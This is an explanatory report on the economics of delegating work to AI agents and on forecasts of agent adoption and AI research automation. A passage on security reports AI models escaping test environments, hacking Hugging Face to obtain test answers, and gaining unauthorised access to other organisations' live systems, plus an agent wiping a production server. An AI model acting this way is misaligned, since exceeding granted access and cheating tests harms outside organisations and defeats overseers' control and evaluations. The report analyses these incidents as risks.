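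The available data also tend to exclude the runs most likely to last for days. Johnston and colleagues left out work that Codex did as part of automated scripts. Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from roughly 235,000 people, covered only interactive sessions. An agent left running unattended over a weekend could be missing from both data sets.

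## When is it worth handing a task to an agent?

A task is worth handing to an agent when the expected cost, including checks and mistakes, is lower than the cost of having a person do it. This depends on the task as well as the agent's reliability, so an agent that fails often can be worth using on some tasks even if a far more reliable agent isn't worth using on others.

### The break-even condition

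Suppose a firm spends h to have a bookkeeper compare a batch of supplier invoices with its orders. The firm could give the batch to an agent instead.

1. It pays a to brief and run the agent, and v for someone to check the result, whether or not the agent succeeds.
2. The agent succeeds with probability p, and the firm has nothing more to pay.
3. If the agent fails, the checker notices with probability 1 − m. The bookkeeper then does the job by hand, at cost h.
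4. With probability m the checker misses the failure, and the firm loses L, for example by paying a false invoice.

Delegation therefore pays when

a + v + (1 − p)[(1 − m)h + mL] < h

or, solving for the success rate, when

p > 1 − (h − a − v) / ((1 − m)h + mL)

Say h is $400, a is $40 and v is $100. If the checker never misses a failure, the agent saves money when p exceeds 35%, so it can fail on nearly two-thirds of batches and still be worth using. If the checker misses one failure in ten and each miss costs $5,000, the average failure costs $860 instead of $400, and p must exceed about 70%.

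The required success rate varies enormously with the checking and the stakes, even when h and a stay the same.

| How the firm checks the work | v | m | L | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test that catches every failure | $5 | 0 | Any | 11% |
| Person who catches every failure | $100 | 0 | Any | 35% |
| Person who needs three times as long | $300 | 0 | Any | 85% |
| Person who misses one failure in ten | $100 | 10% | $5,000 | 70% |
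| The same person, with higher stakes | $100 | 10% | $50,000 | 95% |
| Nobody, with low stakes | $0 | 100% | $500 | 28% |
| Nobody, with moderate stakes | $0 | 100% | $5,000 | 93% |

So adoption doesn't start at any single success rate. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time, as OpenAI's did in October on tasks of two to four hours, would be worth using in three of these seven cases.

A firm can also use the formula to decide when to stop checking. In the case with a 70% threshold, the agent becomes worth using without checks at a 93% success rate, but checking still saves money until the rate passes about 97.6%. People may therefore rely on an agent for years before they stop reviewing its work.

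One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, a newsletter post by a business professor, applies a simpler version to GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. The tasks took experts seven hours on average, and checking the AI's answer took one hour. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts 72% of the time. Trying the AI on every task and redoing the failures would save about three hours per task, after allowing roughly an hour for writing instructions. This assumes that the expert spots every bad answer. OpenAI's own figure is much larger, with models doing some GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but SmartBrief's *The AI management advantage will decide the next productivity race* points out that it leaves out oversight, repeated attempts and integration.

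The formula is biased against agents in one way, because it leaves out the person's mistakes. If the bookkeeper also makes a $5,000 mistake on one batch in 20, doing the job by hand costs $650 on average, and the 70% threshold falls to 53%.

### Who bears the loss

An employee who delegates a task may bear only a small part of the loss if it goes wrong. Suppose a missed failure costs the firm $5,000 but costs the bookkeeper only $500 worth of trouble. If the agent succeeds half the time and the bookkeeper values time at the same rate as the firm, the bookkeeper's expected cost is $290 for delegating without a check, $345 for delegating with one, and $400 for doing the job by hand. The firm's expected cost when the bookkeeper delegates without a check is $2,540.

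*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict with a worker who chooses how often to delegate and how hard to check. The worker's best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in checking ability can switch it from one to the other. Better AI can leave the employer worse off if workers who check badly respond by delegating more. The result is theoretical, but it means employers can't infer from heavy use that delegation is benefiting them.

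L also depends on what the agent can access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists reversibility, cost and how hard the result is to verify among the traits of a task that matter for delegation. A writer at Epoch AI had an agent copy an article into a newsletter editor, a job that takes a person about two hours, and the agent's cursor hovered over the publish button. A click would have sent garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. Without access to that button, the agent could have done little harm.

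Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a much more damaging case. The agent had access to the production server and reportedly wiped months of work. A backup the agent couldn't reach would have made the loss minor, even if the agent were no better.

### What else delays deployment

Even when an agent comes out ahead in the calculation, the firm may not be able to give it the job, because much of what employees know about their work isn't written down. Bussewitz (2026), an Associated Press article on firms that rehire people after replacing them with AI, cites experts who say that firms often document their procedures poorly, including those for bookkeeping. A new bookkeeper can learn the procedures by asking colleagues, but agents so far learn little on the job.

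An agent also needs access to the firm's software. Forrester's *Agentic AI Runs On Integration, Not Data Lakes* calls an agent without integration "merely an answer engine", because it can't act. Programming was suited to agents earlier than other work because it is mostly text, comes in separable pieces and already has tight feedback loops. In Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year*, Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, describes other knowledge work as "10 times messier" and says that much software still has to be built before a jump in capability automates a task. Box sells software to businesses, so Levie has a commercial interest in that view, but it is consistent with programming's large lead in the use of agents.

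Security is a separate problem, because an agent can complete its task and still do damage elsewhere. Suppose one task in 10,000 leads to a breach that costs $5 million. That adds $500 to the expected cost of every task, more than the $400 it costs to have a person do the job. If tighter permissions limit the damage to $50,000, the added expected cost falls to $5 per task.

Such fears became much more concrete in the summer of 2026. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists the incidents:

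- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a test.
- Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One had gone unnoticed for months.
- In August, Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an outside company's systems during a security test, and researchers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had left its test environment to look up answers.

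Most of these models were taking capability tests, often hacking tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent that processes invoices would break into a system. But they show that a model can pursue an ordinary goal using access that nobody meant to give it. OpenAI also paused some of its AI development for two weeks, its first pause for safety reasons. According to Fortune (2026), the company had judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk.

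Banks have responded by restricting agents. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes limits on outside agents that act in customers' accounts. In November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that banks were also tightening controls on their own agents. The banks involved are mid-sized, according to The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026). A more capable model doesn't necessarily help, since it may also be better at getting around controls.

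Someone must also be responsible for what an agent does. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, imagines agents negotiating a 20,000-page contract and asks whether a person who signs it should be liable for terms that nobody could fully read. In regulated firms, record-keeping alone can be expensive. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* describes a "trust tax" that requires a firm to log every autonomous action and be able to defend it to an auditor. Forrester finds that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have them in meaningful production.

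Firms also have to reorganise work around agents to get much out of them, because the steps that agents don't speed up soon limit how fast the whole task gets done. Some reorganisation is under way in customer service. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 service leaders and found that 85% were expanding the responsibilities of their human staff as AI took over simpler contacts, while 31% had made or planned layoffs because of AI.

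Staff can slow all of this down. Bryan points out that an agent depends on people for information, and workers may hide how productive a new method is if it threatens their position. Managers whose careers depend on an agent's decisions will try to influence it. Bank of New York seems to be a favourable case, because Forrester says its workforce is ready to manage highly autonomous agents. Yet Forrester finds that even this bank hasn't captured the full promised value of agents.

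### Deployments that firms cut back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a company retreating from replacing workers with AI. It claimed that its AI could do the work of about 700 customer service agents, ITPro reports, and for months it boasted of having cut more than a thousand jobs. In May 2025, according to Ivanova (2025), its chief executive said that the approach had led to "lower quality" and that the company was recruiting people again. It still planned to use AI for basic support, with people providing a premium service.

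The break-even condition suggests why customer service is harder to hand to an agent than it looks. Suppose a conversation costs $5 with a person and 50 cents with AI. Having someone check each conversation would use up most of the saving, so nearly all go unchecked. To break even, the AI must succeed 77.5% of the time if a badly handled conversation costs the company $20 in lost business, and 95.5% of the time if it costs $100. An easy way to reach a person lowers the required success rate, because dissatisfied customers then do the checking themselves.

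Ford had a similar experience with quality control, though its tools weren't strictly agents. In June 2026 it said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools fell short. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a Ford vice president as saying the company had mistakenly thought AI and a set of design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. The veterans presumably knew things that the requirements left out. Ford still describes AI as an important part of its quality gains.

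Failures matter less in sales. Salesforce, which both sells and uses agents, says its sales agent has contacted tens of thousands of potential customers and booked hundreds of meetings. Most of those messages did not lead to a meeting, but an ignored email does almost no harm, so nobody needs to check each one. The company is also hiring engineers to build custom AI systems with its customers, which suggests that fitting an agent to a firm still takes a lot of human work.

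Nobody knows how common reversals are. Bussewitz notes that companies don't always announce them, and a deployment that works without trouble isn't very newsworthy. The Klarna case also involved older AI that was much weaker than today's.

### How adoption spreads

Once a technology pays for some users, its adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A common formula is

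A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here A(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. If adoption doubles every year at first, it grows from 1% to 10% of the ceiling in about three and a half years and reaches 90% a little over six years later.

Imitation can produce this shape, because adoption speeds up as more users give others a chance to learn from them, then slows when few non-users remain. Differences between firms can produce it too. Some firms can check an agent's work easily and have little at stake if it fails, so delegation is worthwhile for them early. Most firms fall between the extremes and adopt at around the same time, as agents improve, while a few adopt much later.

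Early data are of very little use for estimating the ceiling. Suppose 1% of firms use a product and the number is growing at the rate above. A year later the share would be 1.98% if the ceiling were 100% of firms, and 1.90% if it were 20%. No survey could detect that difference. The ceiling for agents also moves, because every improvement in p or fall in v adds tasks that are worth delegating.

Past technologies took decades to have their full effect. Edison's first central power station opened in New York in 1882, but electricity took about 40 years to show up in productivity figures. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, attributes this lag to the need to redesign factories. Factory owners first used electricity to replace their old power source, which saved a little money. Bigger gains came later, from new layouts and the assembly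 line. Bryan describes a similar delay with tractors, which needed new ploughs, adjustable wheels for different crops, larger farms, grain silos and mechanics before they transformed farming.

Computers followed the same pattern on a shorter timescale. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s, more than a decade after personal computers reached offices.

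Agents don't have to wait for power lines or new machines, so their adoption avoids some of the delay that held back electricity. A developer can deliver a better model to every customer on the day of its release, and a firm can try it on one task for a few dollars. But this doesn't shorten the time it takes to redesign the work.

### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities keep improving quickly. They distinguish four stages: new methods, products built on them, early use by individuals, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. In their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that instant delivery speeds up only one step and has probably made diffusion only slightly faster.

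They report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't holding it back, because earlier technology has already made those parts efficient. The bottlenecks are often regulatory or organisational. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, and a doctor who delegates a decision to AI is still subject to malpractice law and professional codes.

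Use of ChatGPT's thinking models rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use them. OpenAI changed the behaviour of a huge number of people by changing a default, which no seller of electric motors could have done. This would be harder with agents that need access to a firm's accounts, but not with agents inside software the firm already uses.

The strongest reply to the essay is that agents can do some of the work of adoption, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. A capable agent could read a firm's old code, write the connections between its systems, interview the staff and draft the missing procedures. There is already some evidence of this. The venture capitalist Tunguz reports that a few companies in his portfolio now use AI to build integrations in hours that used to take two or three quarters. He has a financial interest in these companies, and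 a working integration is only part of a deployment, but the saving would matter even if he exaggerates it severalfold.

How much time a firm would save by having an agent do its own integration depends on the other delays. Suppose a bank needs 24 months to deploy an agent: nine to connect its systems, six for a security review, six to reorganise and train staff, and three for legal work. If agents cut the systems work to a week, the deployment still takes more than 15 months. Agents could help with the rest, for example by preparing the security review, but the bank's staff and regulators would still have to accept the result. An agent that does its own integration also needs broad access to the firm's systems, which banks have been restricting.

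Competition might get around some of these limits. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument by the trading firm Citadel Securities that even if AI can improve itself, its adoption won't speed itself up in the same way. In Schumpeterian displacement, new firms drive out old ones. A new accounting firm, for example, could build its procedures around agents from the start, with no old systems to connect and no staff to win over. Customers could then switch to it faster than established firms could reorganise. This is plausible in software and much of accounting, where starting a firm is fairly cheap, but less so in banking or medicine, where a new firm needs a licence and faces the same liability as an old one.

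Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. When they wrote that in 2025, they thought the field was nowhere close. METR's later estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes the concession more important, though faster research would not by itself shorten a security review. The best evidence against their thesis would be old, regulated firms deploying agents in a few months, with the agents doing most of the integration. So far, the clearest examples of fast adoption come from programming, where users could start with their existing access and tests.

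## How is an adoption forecast built from benchmark results?

A benchmark trend can suggest when agents will be able to do a kind of work. Forecasting when people will routinely delegate it to them requires several more assumptions, which most published forecasts of AI progress don't include.

### The five links

The forecast is a chain of five steps, each with its own assumption.

1. Choose a measure of capability. The time horizon is the usual choice. This assumes that the benchmark's tasks resemble the work in question. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows how much the choice matters. It forecasts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas, while METR's tasks give about a working week.
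2. Extrapolate the measure. This assumes a particular growth curve.
3. Convert the result to real work by dividing by the benchmark-to-work gap. This assumes that a gap measured on tasks of minutes or hours also holds for tasks of weeks.
4. Set the success rate that the use requires, which depends on how costly it is to check the work and to miss a mistake. This assumes that the curve relating success to task length is right in the range that matters.
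5. Add the adoption lag. Simple addition assumes that firms start preparing only once agents are good enough, and that no law or safety pause intervenes.

With steady exponential growth, the whole chain fits in one line:

months until adoption = D × log₂(W × G / H) + L

Here D is the doubling time in months, W is the length of the task in hours, G is the gap, H is today's benchmark horizon at the required success rate, and L is the lag in months. The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. An error of a factor of two in W, G or H shifts the date by one doubling time, but an error in D changes the whole wait for capability proportionally.

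### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that in November 2026 the best agents have a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of five hours, an eighth as long. We want to forecast when agents will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a working month, or 160 hours.

The 80% horizon has to double five times to grow from 5 hours to 160. That takes 18 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR recently found, or 35 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

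Those figures are for benchmark tasks. If the gap is 30, near the lower of Naam's estimates, the 80% horizon on delegated work is ten minutes today. It has to grow by a factor of 960, or about 9.9 doublings, which takes 36 or 69 months.

| Doubling time | Gap | Agents are able to do the work | Routine use after a one-year lag | Routine use after a five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | None | May 2028 | May 2029 | May 2033 |
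| 7 months | None | October 2029 | October 2030 | October 2034 |
| 3.6 months | 30 | November 2029 | November 2030 | November 2034 |
| 7 months | 30 | August 2032 | August 2033 | August 2037 |

The same starting horizon gives adoption dates more than eight years apart. The lag moves the date most, by four years in every row. The gap moves it by 18 months if progress is fast and 34 months if it is slow, and the doubling time has a similar effect. So even a perfect forecast of capability would leave a lot of uncertainty about adoption.

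The required success rate can matter just as much. The next table gives the horizon at each rate, based on METR's curve and leaving out the gap and the lag.

| Success rate needed | Horizon in November 2026 | Doublings to reach 160 hours | Months, doubling every 3.6 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 80% | 5 hours | 5 | 18 | 35 |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 6.8 | 24 | 47 |
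| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 11.9 | 43 | 84 |

A firm that checks all of an agent's work and can tolerate failure half the time might use agents for month-long tasks years before a firm that needs a 99% success rate, though the 99% row is the least reliable.

People can also use agents on month-long projects before agents can handle a whole month's work, because a manager can divide a project into day-long pieces and check each one. Reaching 80% on eight-hour tasks with a gap of 30 takes about 5.6 doublings, so this supervised use would be possible 16 to 30 months before the forecast date for month-long tasks, which is when agents could do the whole project without a manager's planning.

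### If the gap widens

The calculation so far holds the gap at 30. If the gap itself doubles every X months, the horizon on real work grows more slowly than the benchmark horizon, with a doubling time of

1 / (1/D − 1/X)

| Gap | Months until capable, benchmark doubling every 3.6 | Months until capable, benchmark doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 30 | 36 | 69 |
| Starts at 30, doubles every two years | 42 | 98 |
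| Starts at 30, doubles every year | 51 | 166 |

A widening gap can add years to the forecast when benchmark results improve slowly, but it has little effect when they improve quickly. If the gap doubled as fast as the benchmark horizon, agents would never get better at the work. The 166-month case isn't very believable, though, because by its end the gap would be a factor of more than 400,000, and agents would be finishing benchmark tasks thousands of years long while failing at a month of ordinary work.

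One way to avoid the gap is to extrapolate directly from performance on real work. The 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's figures for delegated tasks grew 2.6-fold between March and October 2026, or doubled about every five months. At that pace it would reach 160 hours in the spring of 2029. The implied 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold and would not reach 160 hours until about 2041. These projections come from two points in time at one company, and the 80% figures are particularly fragile. But they suggest that a forecaster could expect agents to complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029 and, without contradiction, expect them to take another decade to do so reliably.

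### Which growth curve?

A steady exponential is the simplest choice, and it has fitted METR's data well. Forecasters have to judge how far to extend it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, suggests that a trend will last about as long as it already has. METR's horizons go back to 2019, so by this rule they should keep growing exponentially until about 2033. The faster growth began only around 2024, so the rule would extend it to about 2029.

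Small changes in the doubling time add up over many doublings. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, or 10% more. With a constant gap of 30, agents would reach 80% on month-long tasks after roughly the following times.

| Growth | Months, first doubling takes 3.6 | Months, first doubling takes 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% quicker | 23 | 45 |
| Every doubling the same | 36 | 69 |
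| Each doubling 10% slower | 57 | 110 |

One of the two main arguments for faster-than-exponential growth is that AI speeds up AI research. The best evidence for this is METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra argues that this finding implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves.

1. Capabilities depend on software improvements and on the computing power used in training. If software is responsible for the whole acceleration, it must be improving two to three times as fast.
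2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to have them. If the two matter about equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to software progress, or about four to nine times.
3. The easy ideas go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. That brings the boost to perhaps ten times.

If better models speed up researchers further, progress compounds. The estimate is very uncertain because squaring the boost magnifies any error in it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points to computing power for experiments as another likely cause of the acceleration. The feedback loop is weaker if some of the acceleration comes from extra chips rather than better models.

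The other argument comes from the definition of a time horizon. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend must at some point rise faster than any exponential. This is correct, but it doesn't establish when the curve should start to bend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the setting for this bend could move the AI Futures Project's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. It's probably better to use another forecasting method, since this one can shift by 21 years because of a single poorly measured number.

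Growth could also slow down. Computing power can't keep expanding at the recent rate, because chip production, investment and energy are limited. The easy gains from reinforcement learning may run out sooner. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo favoured the explanation that growth had sped up since 2024 because companies were rapidly increasing the share of training devoted to reinforcement learning. If that's right, growth should fall back towards the older rate once reinforcement learning makes up most of training. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for one more year and every seven months after that, the 36-month wait in the example would become 58 months.

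Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. METR had found no slowdown by November 2026, which counts against an early slowdown but not against one in 2028.

### How the AI Futures Project builds its forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a month-by-month story of AI progress and was published alongside research on timelines. One model in that research extended METR's horizons until they were long enough for a "superhuman coder". This was defined as an AI that could match the output of a coding staff 30 times the size of a company's own, with every programmer as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. With its middle settings, the model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizons grew faster than exponentially and in September 2028 if they didn't. At the time of publication, the forecasters considered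 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025, which replaced the group's earlier model, works in three stages. The first predicts when AI will automate coding, starting from METR's trend and adjusting it for computing power, the number of human researchers and the help AI gives them. The second covers research taste and ends when an AI makes human researchers obsolete. The third simulates how fast such an AI would improve itself. Many of the settings are intuitive guesses, so the group runs the model many times with different values.

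With middle settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model's earlier date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the difference:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help to research before it can fully automate coding | About 2 years later |
| New estimates for settings, mostly about horizon growth | About 1 year later |
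| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year later |

Better modelling changed the forecast more than new evidence did, so a published date like this partly reflects what the forecasters have thought to include so far.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" soon moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is a lower bar than the superhuman coder, and is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

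In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stopped relying mainly on time horizons because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

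This is a better target than a time horizon, but a worse starting point, because current uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for it is 1.04, based on METR's trial, which probably understated the effect. An Anthropic staff survey produced an estimate of 4. Starting from 1.04 would delay the forecast date by almost two years, to the spring of 2030.

### The November update

Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35%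 to 65%.

They estimated the date in several ways. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. They also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, the figure implied by METR's report. Those simulations gave a median of February 2027. The date was later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

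Most of the methods depend on information about one company, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The filtered simulations may also be a poor guide, because even the most aggressive version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Progress might be on an unusually fast path that the model already allowed for, in which case the few simulations that match the speed-up are the right ones to use. But the model might instead be wrong, and then it's unclear why those simulations should predict what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions, and they published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent.

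The step from AI research to all white-collar work is the weakest part of the forecast. Tadepalli points out that METR's report doesn't cover this step, and that people with longer timelines tend to doubt it because progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. An AI that runs experiments on AI models very well would still have to find out how a particular firm handles disputed invoices. We think the update is good evidence that AI research could become mostly automated within a few years, but only weak evidence about when agents will do other office work.

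### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model had 33 settings when Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, set out to write a simpler alternative in February 2026. Kwa's model has eight and doesn't use time horizons at all. It has two main equations. The first is for software efficiency S, which measures how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

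S′ is the rate at which S improves, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining share, 1 − f, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each of the others. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power matter, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

The second equation turns capability into automation:

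f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

E is the level of CS, or effective compute, at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation follows capability. The resulting S-shaped curve approaches but never reaches 100%.

With Kwa's estimates, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032 in the median simulation. A rough calculation gives a similar date. Kwa assumed that at the start of 2026, AI could do 25–50% of the tasks, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. Starting from 37.5% automation and using the middle of Kwa's range for v, effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold to reach 99%. At 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until late 2031. This calculation ignores the help from automation and the slower growth in computing power that Kwa expects after 2029, but these two effects partly cancel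 out.

The same calculation gives early 2029 at the fast end of the range for v and mid-2034 at the slow end. Kwa's tests also found that v and β matter most. Almost nothing is known about v, because measuring it would require repeated studies of how much real work each generation of models can take over.

METR describes several of the model's assumptions as deliberately conservative, such as never allowing full automation. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on it and doesn't put much weight on the exact date, but thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That claim seems too strong because many of these models share the same inputs, though a model without time horizons did give dates close to the AI Futures Project's from a few months earlier.

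### Epoch AI's economic model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) comes closest to forecasting adoption because it models the whole economy. It has three parts. The first turns investment in chips and research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into the share of all work tasks that AI can do. The third turns automation into economic output, part of which pays for more chips and research.

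The share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, from the point where automation takes off to the point where AI can do all of them. The distance between these points is called the "FLOP gap", after the floating-point operations used to measure computing. A wider gap makes automation more gradual. For example, suppose AI can do 10% of tasks at take-off and the gap is a factor of 10,000. Once effective compute has grown 100-fold, AI is halfway across the gap on the logarithmic scale and can do 55% of tasks.

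As in Amdahl's law, the tasks that only people can do limit the gains from automating the rest. GATE still predicts very fast growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that world output grows 12% a year by the time AI has automated 40% of tasks, even with added friction from cautious investors, underfunded research and workers who can't easily change jobs. With its middle settings, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

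But GATE has no lag of the kind in the worked example. Investment takes time in the model because building up chips and other capital too quickly is costly. Once a task is worth automating, however, an imaginary planner who controls the whole economy assigns AI to it. The model leaves out security reviews, licensing boards and managers who prefer the old system. Workers either move to other tasks instantly or never move. *GATE* lists the lack of market competition as a limitation and suggests adding regulation to the model in future. Because GATE models how much automation would be worth, it is a rough guide to the fastest adoption the economics would allow.

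### Surveys and sales forecasts

Surveyed experts can take all these obstacles into account, but nobody can see how they do it. The largest regular survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It questions AI scientists, economists and others, as well as superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a 2025 report on its first three surveys, found that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which suggests they answered with care.

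The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May forecasts of when AI will reach a specific milestone. To meet it, a commercially available AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The median expert forecast was 2050, and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047.

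Both dates assume that the milestone happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). They gave a 75% chance by 2065 if it happens this century, so the overall chance probably reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast, which they aren't, but it reflects the panel's beliefs better than the 2050 date does.

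Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for automating every human occupation. The two milestones are close in meaning, but the second may make respondents think of particular jobs, such as judge or nurse, and the obstacles to automating them.

Market analysts usually forecast spending instead, which is tied to adoption because people pay for agents only when they use them or expect to. But sales also depend on prices. If people give agents twice as much work and the price per task halves, sales stay flat while adoption doubles. Sales growth is also hard to extrapolate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most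 of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The paper gives this extrapolation some weight because AI could in principle do almost any work, but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

### Why the dates differ by decades

The forecasts put dates on very different events, and all except the Forecasting Research Institute's come from models or extrapolated trends.

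| Forecast | What it predicts | Date | Stops short of adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the curve | Yes |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, December 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2031 | Yes |
| METR, February 2026 | AI can do 99% of AI research | 2032 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Yes |
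| *GATE*, March 2025 | AI can do all work tasks | 2034 | Partly: it has investment costs but no delay within firms |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every desk job | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Yes |

A superhuman AI researcher has to be good at one kind of work, at companies that want to automate it and can check many of the results. The panel's milestone requires AI to master every desk job, including the most awkward ones. Both forecasts could therefore be right if AI reached the first milestone in 2027 and the second in 2050. None of these dates is an adoption date as the worked example defines it, so a reader would have to add a lag to each.

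The forecasts also make different assumptions about politics. The AI Futures Project now predicts what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, which excludes a pause, a new licensing law or a war that cuts off the supply of chips. The panel's experts could allow for all of these.

A single date also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In December 2025 Eli Lifland's median for an automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. Most of that range lies after the median, because an automated coder can't arrive much sooner than next year, but progress could stall for decades. In such a lopsided distribution, the most likely year comes well before the median, so someone can call 2027 the most likely year and still think the automated coder will probably arrive later.

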